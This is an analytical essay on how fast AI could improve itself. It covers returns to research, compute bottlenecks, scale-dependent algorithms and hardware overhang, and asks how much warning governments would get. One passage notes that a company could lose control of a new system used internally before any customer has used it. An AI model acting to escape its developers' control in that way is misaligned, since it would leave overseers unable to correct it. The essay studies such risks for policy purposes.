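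Growth can keep accelerating even if every round includes the same wait, as long as each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord calls the time one round of a feedback loop takes the "generation time". If it cannot fall below some minimum and each round improves AI by the same proportion, growth settles into a steady exponential. Suppose new chips arrive every two years. If each delivery doubles the stock, it grows 32-fold in ten years. If the deliveries instead multiply the stock by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it grows almost 33,000-fold.

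The size of each delivery of chips depends on how fast industry can expand. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. Chip production could grow faster than that for a while by taking materials and machines from other industries, and better chip designs would add to the gains.

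In the gradual scenario, the limit also loosens over time, because AI finds faster ways to build. If the first doubling of the chip stock takes 24 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the next three take 18, about 14 and about 10 months. A government that needs a year to pass a law could respond within any of the first three doublings, but the fourth would end before the law passed.

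## Takeoff that needs no new chips

A software-only takeoff does not have to wait for new factories, data centers or power stations, so outsiders have only as much warning time as the research takes. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first AI systems able to do all of AI research could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even if compute stayed fixed.

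### How the loop works

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of at least millions of AI researchers per developer on OpenAI's chips, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower.

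Suppose these AI researchers find a way to run the same model with half as many calculations. Once the company installs the new code, the same chips run 40 million researchers instead of 20 million. The larger workforce finds the next gain and grows again. If the researchers instead find a better training method, the company can train a more capable model, and each researcher then does better work even if their number stays the same.

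Chan and colleagues expect an automated workforce to grow 100-fold within months or years, even if efficiency gains continue at today's pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But a growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because new ideas get harder to find.

### Why the loop speeds up when *r* is above 1

The returns to research effort, *r*, show which of these two forces is stronger. The table gives the result for three values of *r*, assuming that the AI workforce doubles whenever software efficiency does and that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the speed of research.

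| *r* | Research needed for the next doubling | Research the loop supplies | Time the next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as much | Twice as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as much | The same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 2 times as much | About 70% as long |

Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. In the model Chan and colleagues use, *r* is therefore λ divided by β, where λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

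Two loops with the same *r* can therefore accelerate at very different rates. If λ is 1.4 and β is 1, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. If λ is 0.14 and β is 0.1, *r* is still 1.4, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time.

### Estimates of *r*

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, so only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

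Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision work that a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from growth in staff and compute at OpenAI since late 2022, and got just under 1. Including academic research, which those figures leave out, would probably raise the result. Adjusting for limited experiment compute would push all their estimates below 1.

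In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate for computer vision and adjust it step by step.

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods improve models after training | 4 |
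| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that came with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimated range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that *r* is above 1, so the estimates weakly favor acceleration. The final figure depends heavily on judgment. For example, without the step for fine-tuning, the same calculation gives about 0.8, and the loop slows down.

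### From today's pace to ten times faster

Chan and colleagues work out how quickly the loop would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right. Across the three fields, those estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so they use 4.5 months for the first doubling. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

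| Doubling | Length in months | Ends in month | Total efficiency gain | Pace of software progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2-fold | 1.3 times today's |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8-fold | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32-fold | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128-fold | 6.8 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512-fold | 11.8 times |

Software progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months, but it does not reach double today's pace until after month 9. A government that waits for the pace to double before acting would have less than eight months until the pace is tenfold. A government that waits for it to triple would have about four and a half months.

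Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If a company ordered extra capacity on the day it automated its research, software progress would become ten times as fast about seven months before the upgrade was finished.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that neither compute nor data runs short, and that *r* stays constant. It also assumes that research effort grows in proportion to software quality. The formula gives infinite efficiency before month 19, so it cannot hold indefinitely. Chan and colleagues say that such models break down at extreme amounts of research labor, but nobody knows how far the models can be trusted.

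Two of the inputs are especially doubtful. One is the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume a less than twofold speedup because researchers duplicate each other's work, and Forethought uses a λ of 0.6. The other is the first doubling time of 4.5 months, which is the same as today's even though millions of new researchers would presumably speed up the work at once. Forethought estimates that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

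These two inputs have opposite effects. The next table shows how many months software progress would take to reach ten times today's pace, with *r* held at its average of about 1.4.

| | No immediate jump | Jump to twice today's pace | Jump to eight times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.4 | 17 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| λ = 0.6 | 37 | 16.5 | 1 |

With the lower λ and no jump, there would be time to upgrade a chip factory before the pace increased tenfold. With an eightfold jump, almost all the acceleration would come at the start, whichever λ is right. The 17-month figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of how a loop accelerates than as a forecast.

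### Full automation and data

A jump of that size requires AI that can do nearly all of the research, and people disagree about how close this is. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks AI will match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He argues that AI research rewards persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, the same skills that have solved so many mathematical problems. AI companies also care more about whether a method works than about the theory behind it.

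In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is a reason to doubt that full automation has arrived, but it is weaker evidence about next year's systems. A company might also get much of the speed-up from AI that can test thousands of small changes but can't write a good paper.

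If automation comes gradually, the jump at full automation will be smaller, because earlier systems will already have sped up research and found some of the easy improvements. Patel reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks to be twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

The data problem also varies by field. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own training data by attempting problems, then learn from the attempts that succeed. Much of AI research works the same way, since an AI can change a program, run it and measure the result. Biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments, so a software loop could produce excellent AI researchers well before it produced equally good biologists.

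### How much progress in one year

Forethought's forecast allows for an immediate jump and for uncertainty about *r*. Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations, each with different values for the size of the jump, the benefit of adding researchers, the distance to the limits of software, and *r*. They held compute fixed and assumed that nobody paused the work for safety or legal checks.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting into one year or less | Chance of fitting into four months or less |
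|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The years in the first column count progress from both chips and software. Software has contributed about half, so at the old rate software alone would take six years to produce three years of progress, or about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. For comparison, three years separated OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

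The four-month column matters most for warning time. Roughly 70% of the simulations that fit three years of progress into one year also fit it into four months. In most of these cases, a government that planned for a year of rapid change would see the largest changes within four months.

Most of the speed in a typical simulation comes from the immediate jump. With Forethought's median values, each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the one before, compared with 24% in the 17-month calculation. Software progress becomes eight times as fast at the start, speeds up a little more and then slows as improvements get harder to find. If the jump is real, outsiders may have no long period of gradual acceleration to notice, except during the partial automation that leads up to it.

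Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. Its estimate of the jump comes partly from a survey of only five researchers, whose answers ranged from a 2-fold to a 20-fold increase in the pace of AI progress. In a version of the analysis with gradual automation, more than three years of progress in one year is still likely, and more than ten is still unlikely. That makes the broad conclusion more credible, but both versions extrapolate the same past trends.

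### Delays without new hardware

Research can take time even when nobody is waiting for chips. The longest delay is training a new leading model, which takes three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the last four doublings together take only slightly longer than three months. At that pace, the AI researchers would find new training methods faster than the company could build them into a model.

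Suppose the AI workforce improves only when a new model finishes training, once every three months. With the same λ and β and no immediate jump, software progress then takes more than three years, instead of 17 months, to become ten times as fast. The improvement from one model to the next would also grow, and near the end each new model would be dozens of times as efficient as the one before. Ord warns that such large steps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate ability.

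This example exaggerates the delay, since companies can improve a model between training runs by fine-tuning it or installing code that runs it more efficiently. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method needs a tenth of the calculations, a run that took three months can produce an equally capable model in about nine days. Because a gain used to shorten training doesn't also make the model better, the company has to divide each gain between speed and capability. When Forethought added this trade-off to its simulation, the broad conclusion did not change.

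Ord doubts that the very short loops can sustain improvement on their own. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) within seconds, and the new version can be better at writing the next one. But if the model stays the same, the gains will probably run out quickly. Because so much depends on how long each round of improvement takes, he suggests that governments require AI companies to report this time, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

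Experiments cause a further delay because many calculations have to wait for earlier ones. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but cannot finish a single long one much sooner. A research project may also need several experiments in sequence, each depending on the result of the last. If each experiment takes a week and a discovery needs ten in a row, the discovery takes ten weeks even with ten million researchers.

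Large groups of researchers also have to divide the work and combine their results. Copies of one AI model can share code and experimental records immediately, without years of education, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But the copies also share blind spots, so a million of them may try the same ideas, and repeating a discovery adds almost nothing.

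Standard models leave out this limit, so in them doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and this ceiling rises as tools for coordinating them improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, the takeoff may be slower, or progress may continue at a higher but steady rate, so an *r* above 1 is not enough for a takeoff.

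Nobody has good measurements of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, neither the 17-month calculation nor Forethought's forecast can give a reliable date. The delays make a takeoff within days or weeks of automation less likely, but they could still leave outsiders with only months of warning.

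### Warning of a capability and of its effects

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of social change to depend more on how people and organizations change than on capability. Their main example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check that the drugs are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

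This argument is compatible with a rapid software-only takeoff. It concerns the delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability changing people's lives, while *r* concerns how soon AI gains the ability. A government may have two months of warning before AI can design new drugs and another eight years before those drugs reach most patients. It could use the eight years to reform clinical trials, but by then it would be too late to decide whether anyone should build the AI.

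The second interval can also be very short. A company can put a new AI system to work in its own research the day it finishes training, so people could lose control of it before any customer has used it. Outside the company, carrying out a cyberattack takes far less cooperation than introducing a new medicine. Chan and colleagues contrast viruses, which spread by themselves, with vaccines, which people must manufacture and give to one patient at a time. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of a takeoff, and the defenses against it, more than they delay the harm.

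For this reason, economic statistics are a poor early warning of a software-only takeoff. If AI could design a better drug in month 17 of the earlier example, the drug would still be in trials years later, and employment figures might have barely changed. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want early warnings of AI improving itself and plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research.

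## Does AI research itself need more chips?

The software-only timelines assume that a growing workforce of AI researchers can keep making discoveries on a fixed stock of chips. If they also need more experiments, they have to wait for new chips. How much a fixed supply of experiments slows research depends on how well extra labor can substitute for additional experiments.

### Why researchers test ideas on chips

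Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a training method will help, so they train one small model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and try larger models if the result looks good. These experiments take a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models and the other 90% went into experiments.

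Small tests can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that saves memory. It seemed to do little at first because researchers tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, but it became crucial once models grew. By contrast, layer normalization, another common technique, had already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in use. A company that ran only small tests would have kept layer normalization but might have dropped multi-query attention.

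Suppose a company has enough compute for experiments to run 100 tests a week, and it replaces its 200 researchers with 200,000 AI systems. It now has far more ideas but can still run only 100 tests a week. Progress speeds up only if the AI systems pick better ideas to test, learn more from each test or find ways to make the tests smaller.

### How far labor can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more research labor can replace compute. Near 0 it cannot, and above 1 it can replace it entirely. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics:

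F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labor (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. When σ = 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute and labor both equal 1 today and have equal weight (γ = 0.5). At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to F = 2/(1/K + 1/L). If compute stays at 1 while labor grows without limit, 1/L approaches 0 and F approaches 2, so even infinitely many researchers could only double research effort. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At a σ of about 0.83 (five-sixths), it is 2^5, or 32.

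The table shows research effort, compared with today's, when labor grows and compute does not.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labor, the rows are still close together, so someone watching the start of a takeoff would struggle to tell whether it would soon stall. The rows separate only after labor has grown 100-fold or more, and much of the warning time may have passed by then.

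Duplicated work, which λ measures, further lowers the ceiling on the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold increase in research effort makes progress eight times as fast, and doubling it makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

How high the returns to research effort, *r*, must be for the loop to keep accelerating also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, *r* has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labor's weight, or 2 when the weights are equal. (Forethought's estimate of 1.2 for *r* already includes a deduction for fixed experiment compute, so comparing it with 2 would count the same limit twice.) If σ is below 1, research effort levels off at its ceiling and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a lasting explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could have set one off without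 AI.

A σ below 1 still allows a dangerous, temporary speedup in software research. If the speedup is capped at fivefold and no work is duplicated, a company could for a while do nearly five years of software research in one year. That is a lot for a government to absorb, even if research then slows down.

### One history, two estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix.

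They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute came from chip rental rates. They assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

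Their baseline model uses raw compute as the input and estimates σ at 2.58, which means labor and compute are strong substitutes. The alternative model instead uses the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which each take more compute as models grow. It estimates σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, adding researchers would achieve nothing without also running more of these large experiments.

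A hypothetical company shows how changing one assumption can reverse the result. Its staff grows from 100 to 1,000, its research compute and largest training run each grow 10,000-fold, and compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages.

- Measured in raw compute, each researcher now has 1,000 times as much. A tenfold change in relative price went with a 1,000-fold change in use, which gives a σ of 3.
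- Measured in near-frontier experiments, the company can run as many as before, so each researcher has a tenth as many. One experiment needs 10,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 1,000 times as much relative to wages. A 1,000-fold rise in price went with only a tenfold fall in use, which gives a σ of one-third.

The company did the same thing in both calculations. In the first, it bought much more of something that had become cheap, and in the second it kept paying for something that had become very expensive.

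Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with parts of the data and with another way of calculating compute prices.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 estimate is below 1, while the others in its column are above 1. Given the margin of error, the true value could also be slightly above 1. If 0.89 were exactly right, equal weights would give a ceiling of about 300 times today's research effort, which is too high to protect anyone early in a takeoff.

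The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that puts experiments at nine times final training. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, σ is unaffected. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

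The study gives one reason to doubt the baseline, but the test behind it is weaker than it looks. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed σ, and it did. However, research compute was calculated as a fixed share of training compute, so adding training compute puts almost the same numbers on both sides of the equation. That would shift the result even if the baseline were correct, and it also helps explain why the second model fits the data almost perfectly. The study therefore gives good reason to consider the size of experiments, but it cannot show which value of σ is right.

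### Getting more from the same experiments

Before these estimates existed, Epoch AI used one from US manufacturing, where σ between labor and capital is about 0.7. In AI research, that value would imply a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. Epoch AI argued that a similar value would make a software-only takeoff end early. Tom Davidson replied in a 2025 research note for Forethought that he described as rough.

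He thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. AIs doing research might think fast enough to reorganize their work within days or weeks.

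The factory estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, so they leave out the benefit of smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company, instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times, though eight guesses are thin evidence.

His more specific replies concern the experiments. AI researchers could design tests more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, make the code run faster, and learn to predict large-scale results from ever smaller tests. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding or AI-generated training data, may need few large experiments. A shortage of compute stops the takeoff only if it blocks all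 of these routes.

The argument that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments holds only if those experiments can keep using models of the same capability. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a week and its algorithms become ten times as efficient. It can now run 1,000 a week on models as capable as before. But its best model has improved too, and if a useful experiment must use a tenth of the compute that went into that model, the company can still run only 100. Whitfill and Wu base their second model on this objection, which Davidson had anticipated.

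That model also includes a number for how far researchers can scale down an experiment. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. If this number is fixed, it does not affect whether a takeoff happens. But if AI researchers could keep raising it, the supply of useful experiments would grow without new chips, even with σ near 0. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether experiments can keep shrinking.

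Davidson also answers that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Yet software progress did not slow, as it should have if those experiments had been the real limit.

He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and he sees a 10% to 40% chance of a software-only takeoff that raises effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year. So although he wrote the best-known reply to the bottleneck objection, he thinks a takeoff this large is less likely than not.

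### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Davidson's historical answer assumes that past software progress came from research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that much of it came from growing training runs instead. If so, a shortage of large experiments could have held research back without showing up in the figures for software progress.

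"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines the sources of an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models and removed one modern technique at a time. Most techniques made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested made a small modern model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

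The missing gains appeared in comparisons between models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grows with the size of the training run. The Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend gives 1/77 at 2017 training budgets, and even an early version of the Transformer would need only about 1/350 at 2023 budgets. A better way of dividing the training budget between model size and data also helps more at large scale.

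Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured in orders of magnitude. Their total gain is about 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets, compared with perhaps 20-fold for a very small training run.

Some measured software progress needed no new ideas. If a company trains the same kind of modern model with more compute each year, the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays the same. The gain over the LSTM would stop growing as soon as the company stopped adding compute.

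The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. Making the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller changes the total from 3,360-fold to as little as about 500-fold or as much as about 36,000-fold. Scale still accounts for most of the gain in either case, but the exact multiples are much less certain. The study also leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. Better data may explain most of what researchers have called software progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

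Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses earlier figures from the same study to work out how fast progress would have been on fixed compute. Training efficiency doubled about every seven months as budgets grew, but at one fixed, fairly small budget it would have doubled about every 13 months. Almost all of the gain at that fixed budget came from the Transformer.

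A slower start would matter for warning time. If software progress began at seven-thirteenths of the pace assumed in the 17-month calculation, with everything else unchanged, it would take about 32 months to reach ten times its starting pace. Upgrading a chip factory takes roughly two years, so the company could add chips before the fastest phase.

But the past may not show what researchers can do on fixed compute, because they had little reason to try. Companies expected bigger training runs every year and looked for algorithms suited to those runs. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today.

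According to Forethought's notes, scale-dependence could also make a later software-only takeoff more likely. Each increase in compute may make new algorithms worth using, and nobody knows how many the next increase will add. If compute grew by several orders of magnitude and then stopped, AI researchers might find many improvements that today's companies cannot test. A long construction boom would then delay the takeoff but leave less warning once it began.

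### Experiments, AI workers and training runs

"Compute bottleneck" can refer to a shortage of compute for experiments, inference or training, which Cunningham and colleagues treat separately. Software progress does not relieve all these shortages equally.

| Compute for | What a shortage limits | How software progress could relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | How many ideas the company can test | Smaller or better-chosen tests |
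| Inference | How many AI researchers can work, and for how long | Models that cost less to run |
| Training | How capable the next model can be | Methods that work well in small training runs |

The inference shortage is the easiest to relieve, because every gain in inference efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Companies can also move compute between the three uses, or divert it from serving customers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

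But more AI labor does not always help much. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding gains at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed. The result comes from one run on one task, and newer agents may get further, but it suggests that easy improvements can run out even with plenty of AI researchers.

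*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of gain in AI systems that do research, both of which a software-only takeoff needs. Capability gains let AI do a larger share of research tasks. Efficiency gains get more work out of each chip on tasks that AI can already do.

If a project has ten equally long steps and AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes a tenth of its old time, however efficient the AI becomes. Only a more capable AI can take over the last step from humans. But if AI learns to do all ten steps without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

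Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 to efficiency and 3.45 to capability, and a takeoff requires both to exceed 1. The ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In simulations that sample the uncertain inputs, a takeoff occurs 49% of the time, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of cases. The model leaves out experiment compute, and a shortage of experiments would lower the 49% estimate. Its σ of 0.61 describes how easily one research task can replace another, so it is not evidence about experiments.

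Cunningham and colleagues also use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, to estimate how strong the whole loop is today. On their assumptions, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. The loop therefore appears to have been too weak to sustain itself in that period. The gain per point is probably rising, but a low σ would push it back down as experiments became the limit.

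A more general doubt is that intelligence itself may have diminishing returns, as the AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured. An essay on Noahpinion describes current AI as a tool that writes excellent code and beats people at a surprisingly wide range of tasks but has not set off an intelligence explosion. It discusses Chollet's conjecture as one possible explanation.

The absence of an explosion so far is weak evidence for this, since a loop that gains 9% per point when it needs 15% would also produce no explosion. Diminishing returns would not rule out a takeoff, because more and cheaper AI researchers could make up for smaller gains from each improvement in intelligence. The conjecture would matter most if experiments were scarce, since AI researchers would then have to get more out of each test by being smarter. The survey Davidson cites suggests the opposite, but it compares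 only human researchers, and nobody has measured how much a far more intelligent researcher would gain from the same 100 tests.

### An experiment that could settle σ

Data on past spending is unlikely to settle the question, because staff, compute and model size all grew together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for targeted experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues describe one possible design, in which an AI company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. Using AI agents in place of people would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

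The survey would be easy to run but could not determine σ precisely. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labor raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could estimate the effect accurately enough to tell these apart. With 100 times the labor, the difference would be hard to miss, because effort rises 2-fold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if σ is 2. A company can run a trial of that size with AI agents, though it could not hire enough people for one.

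It could assign teams 1, 10 or 100 times the usual number of agents and, separately, either the usual experiment compute or ten times as much. After a few months it would measure how much training compute each team's methods saved. It would need to vary compute as well as labor because a team with more agents might stall either for lack of experiment compute or for the reasons Trammell gives, such as poor coordination or copies that all try the same ideas. If a stalled team made progress again with ten times the compute, that would show that experiment compute had been the limit.

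The company would also have to check the winning methods in much larger training runs, and repeat the trial with a larger target model. If teams needed more experiment compute to achieve the same gain for the larger model, Whitfill and Wu's second model would be closer to the truth, and a takeoff would probably have to wait for chips. If small tests kept finding methods that worked at full size, a takeoff probably would not have to wait. The large runs would make the trial expensive, and only a few companies have enough chips for it. Unless those companies had to publish the results, they would know before governments did whether to expect a construction delay.

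## When the chips already installed are enough

Even if AI research needs more experiments as well as more researchers, a takeoff can happen without new chips if a company already has enough. The sufficiency point is when installed chips are enough to run and sustain automated AI research. Before that point, a company with the right software still has to wait for factories and data centers. After it, people can no longer rely on that delay for protection.

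The company needs enough inference compute to run the AI researchers and, at the same time, enough experiment compute to keep them productive. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, a useful number of AI researchers takes 60,000, and their experiments take 70,000. The company could do either alone, but both together need 130,000 chips, 30,000 more than it has. If someone finds a way to run the same AI on half as many chips, the total falls to 100,000 and the company reaches the sufficiency point without buying more chips.

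Chip delivery schedules alone are not enough to predict when a company will be able to run a useful number of AI researchers. The date also depends on software and on what number counts as useful. A reasonable minimum is enough AI researchers to do as much research as the company's human staff. Providing enough compute for their experiments is harder if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is low, because extra researchers then achieve little without extra compute.

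### Overhang

The sufficiency point resembles Sandberg's hardware overhang, the surplus of computing power that builds up when the software comes late. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) write in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that with such a surplus, AIs could soon outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. In *Hardware overhang*, AI Impacts expects the first powerful AI to be very expensive and stay rare if the software comes first.

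LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the term "computing overhang" for situations where new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Averaged over the 15 years, hardware gave a speedup of about 1.6 times a year and algorithms about 2 times. A surplus of computing power can therefore appear when algorithms need less of it, as well as when more chips are installed.

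An overhang is the amount of spare compute on the day the software arrives, whereas the sufficiency point is a date, which a company can reach with no spare compute. Definitions of overhang also usually count only the compute for running AI systems. A company might have enough chips to run a million AI researchers but too few to test most of their ideas.

Some readers of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* doubted that a large overhang would ever exist. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the book, one argued that if hardware were cheap and helpful, developers would already be using a lot of it. Another thought that overhangs had probably been used up already and were one-off events anyway.

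The first objection is right that companies do not leave chips idle, but a chip running an old model can run a better one as soon as the company installs it. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that intelligence probably has thresholds, as the step from chimpanzees to humans suggests. If so, AI abilities could jump even if every chip were always running the best available AI.

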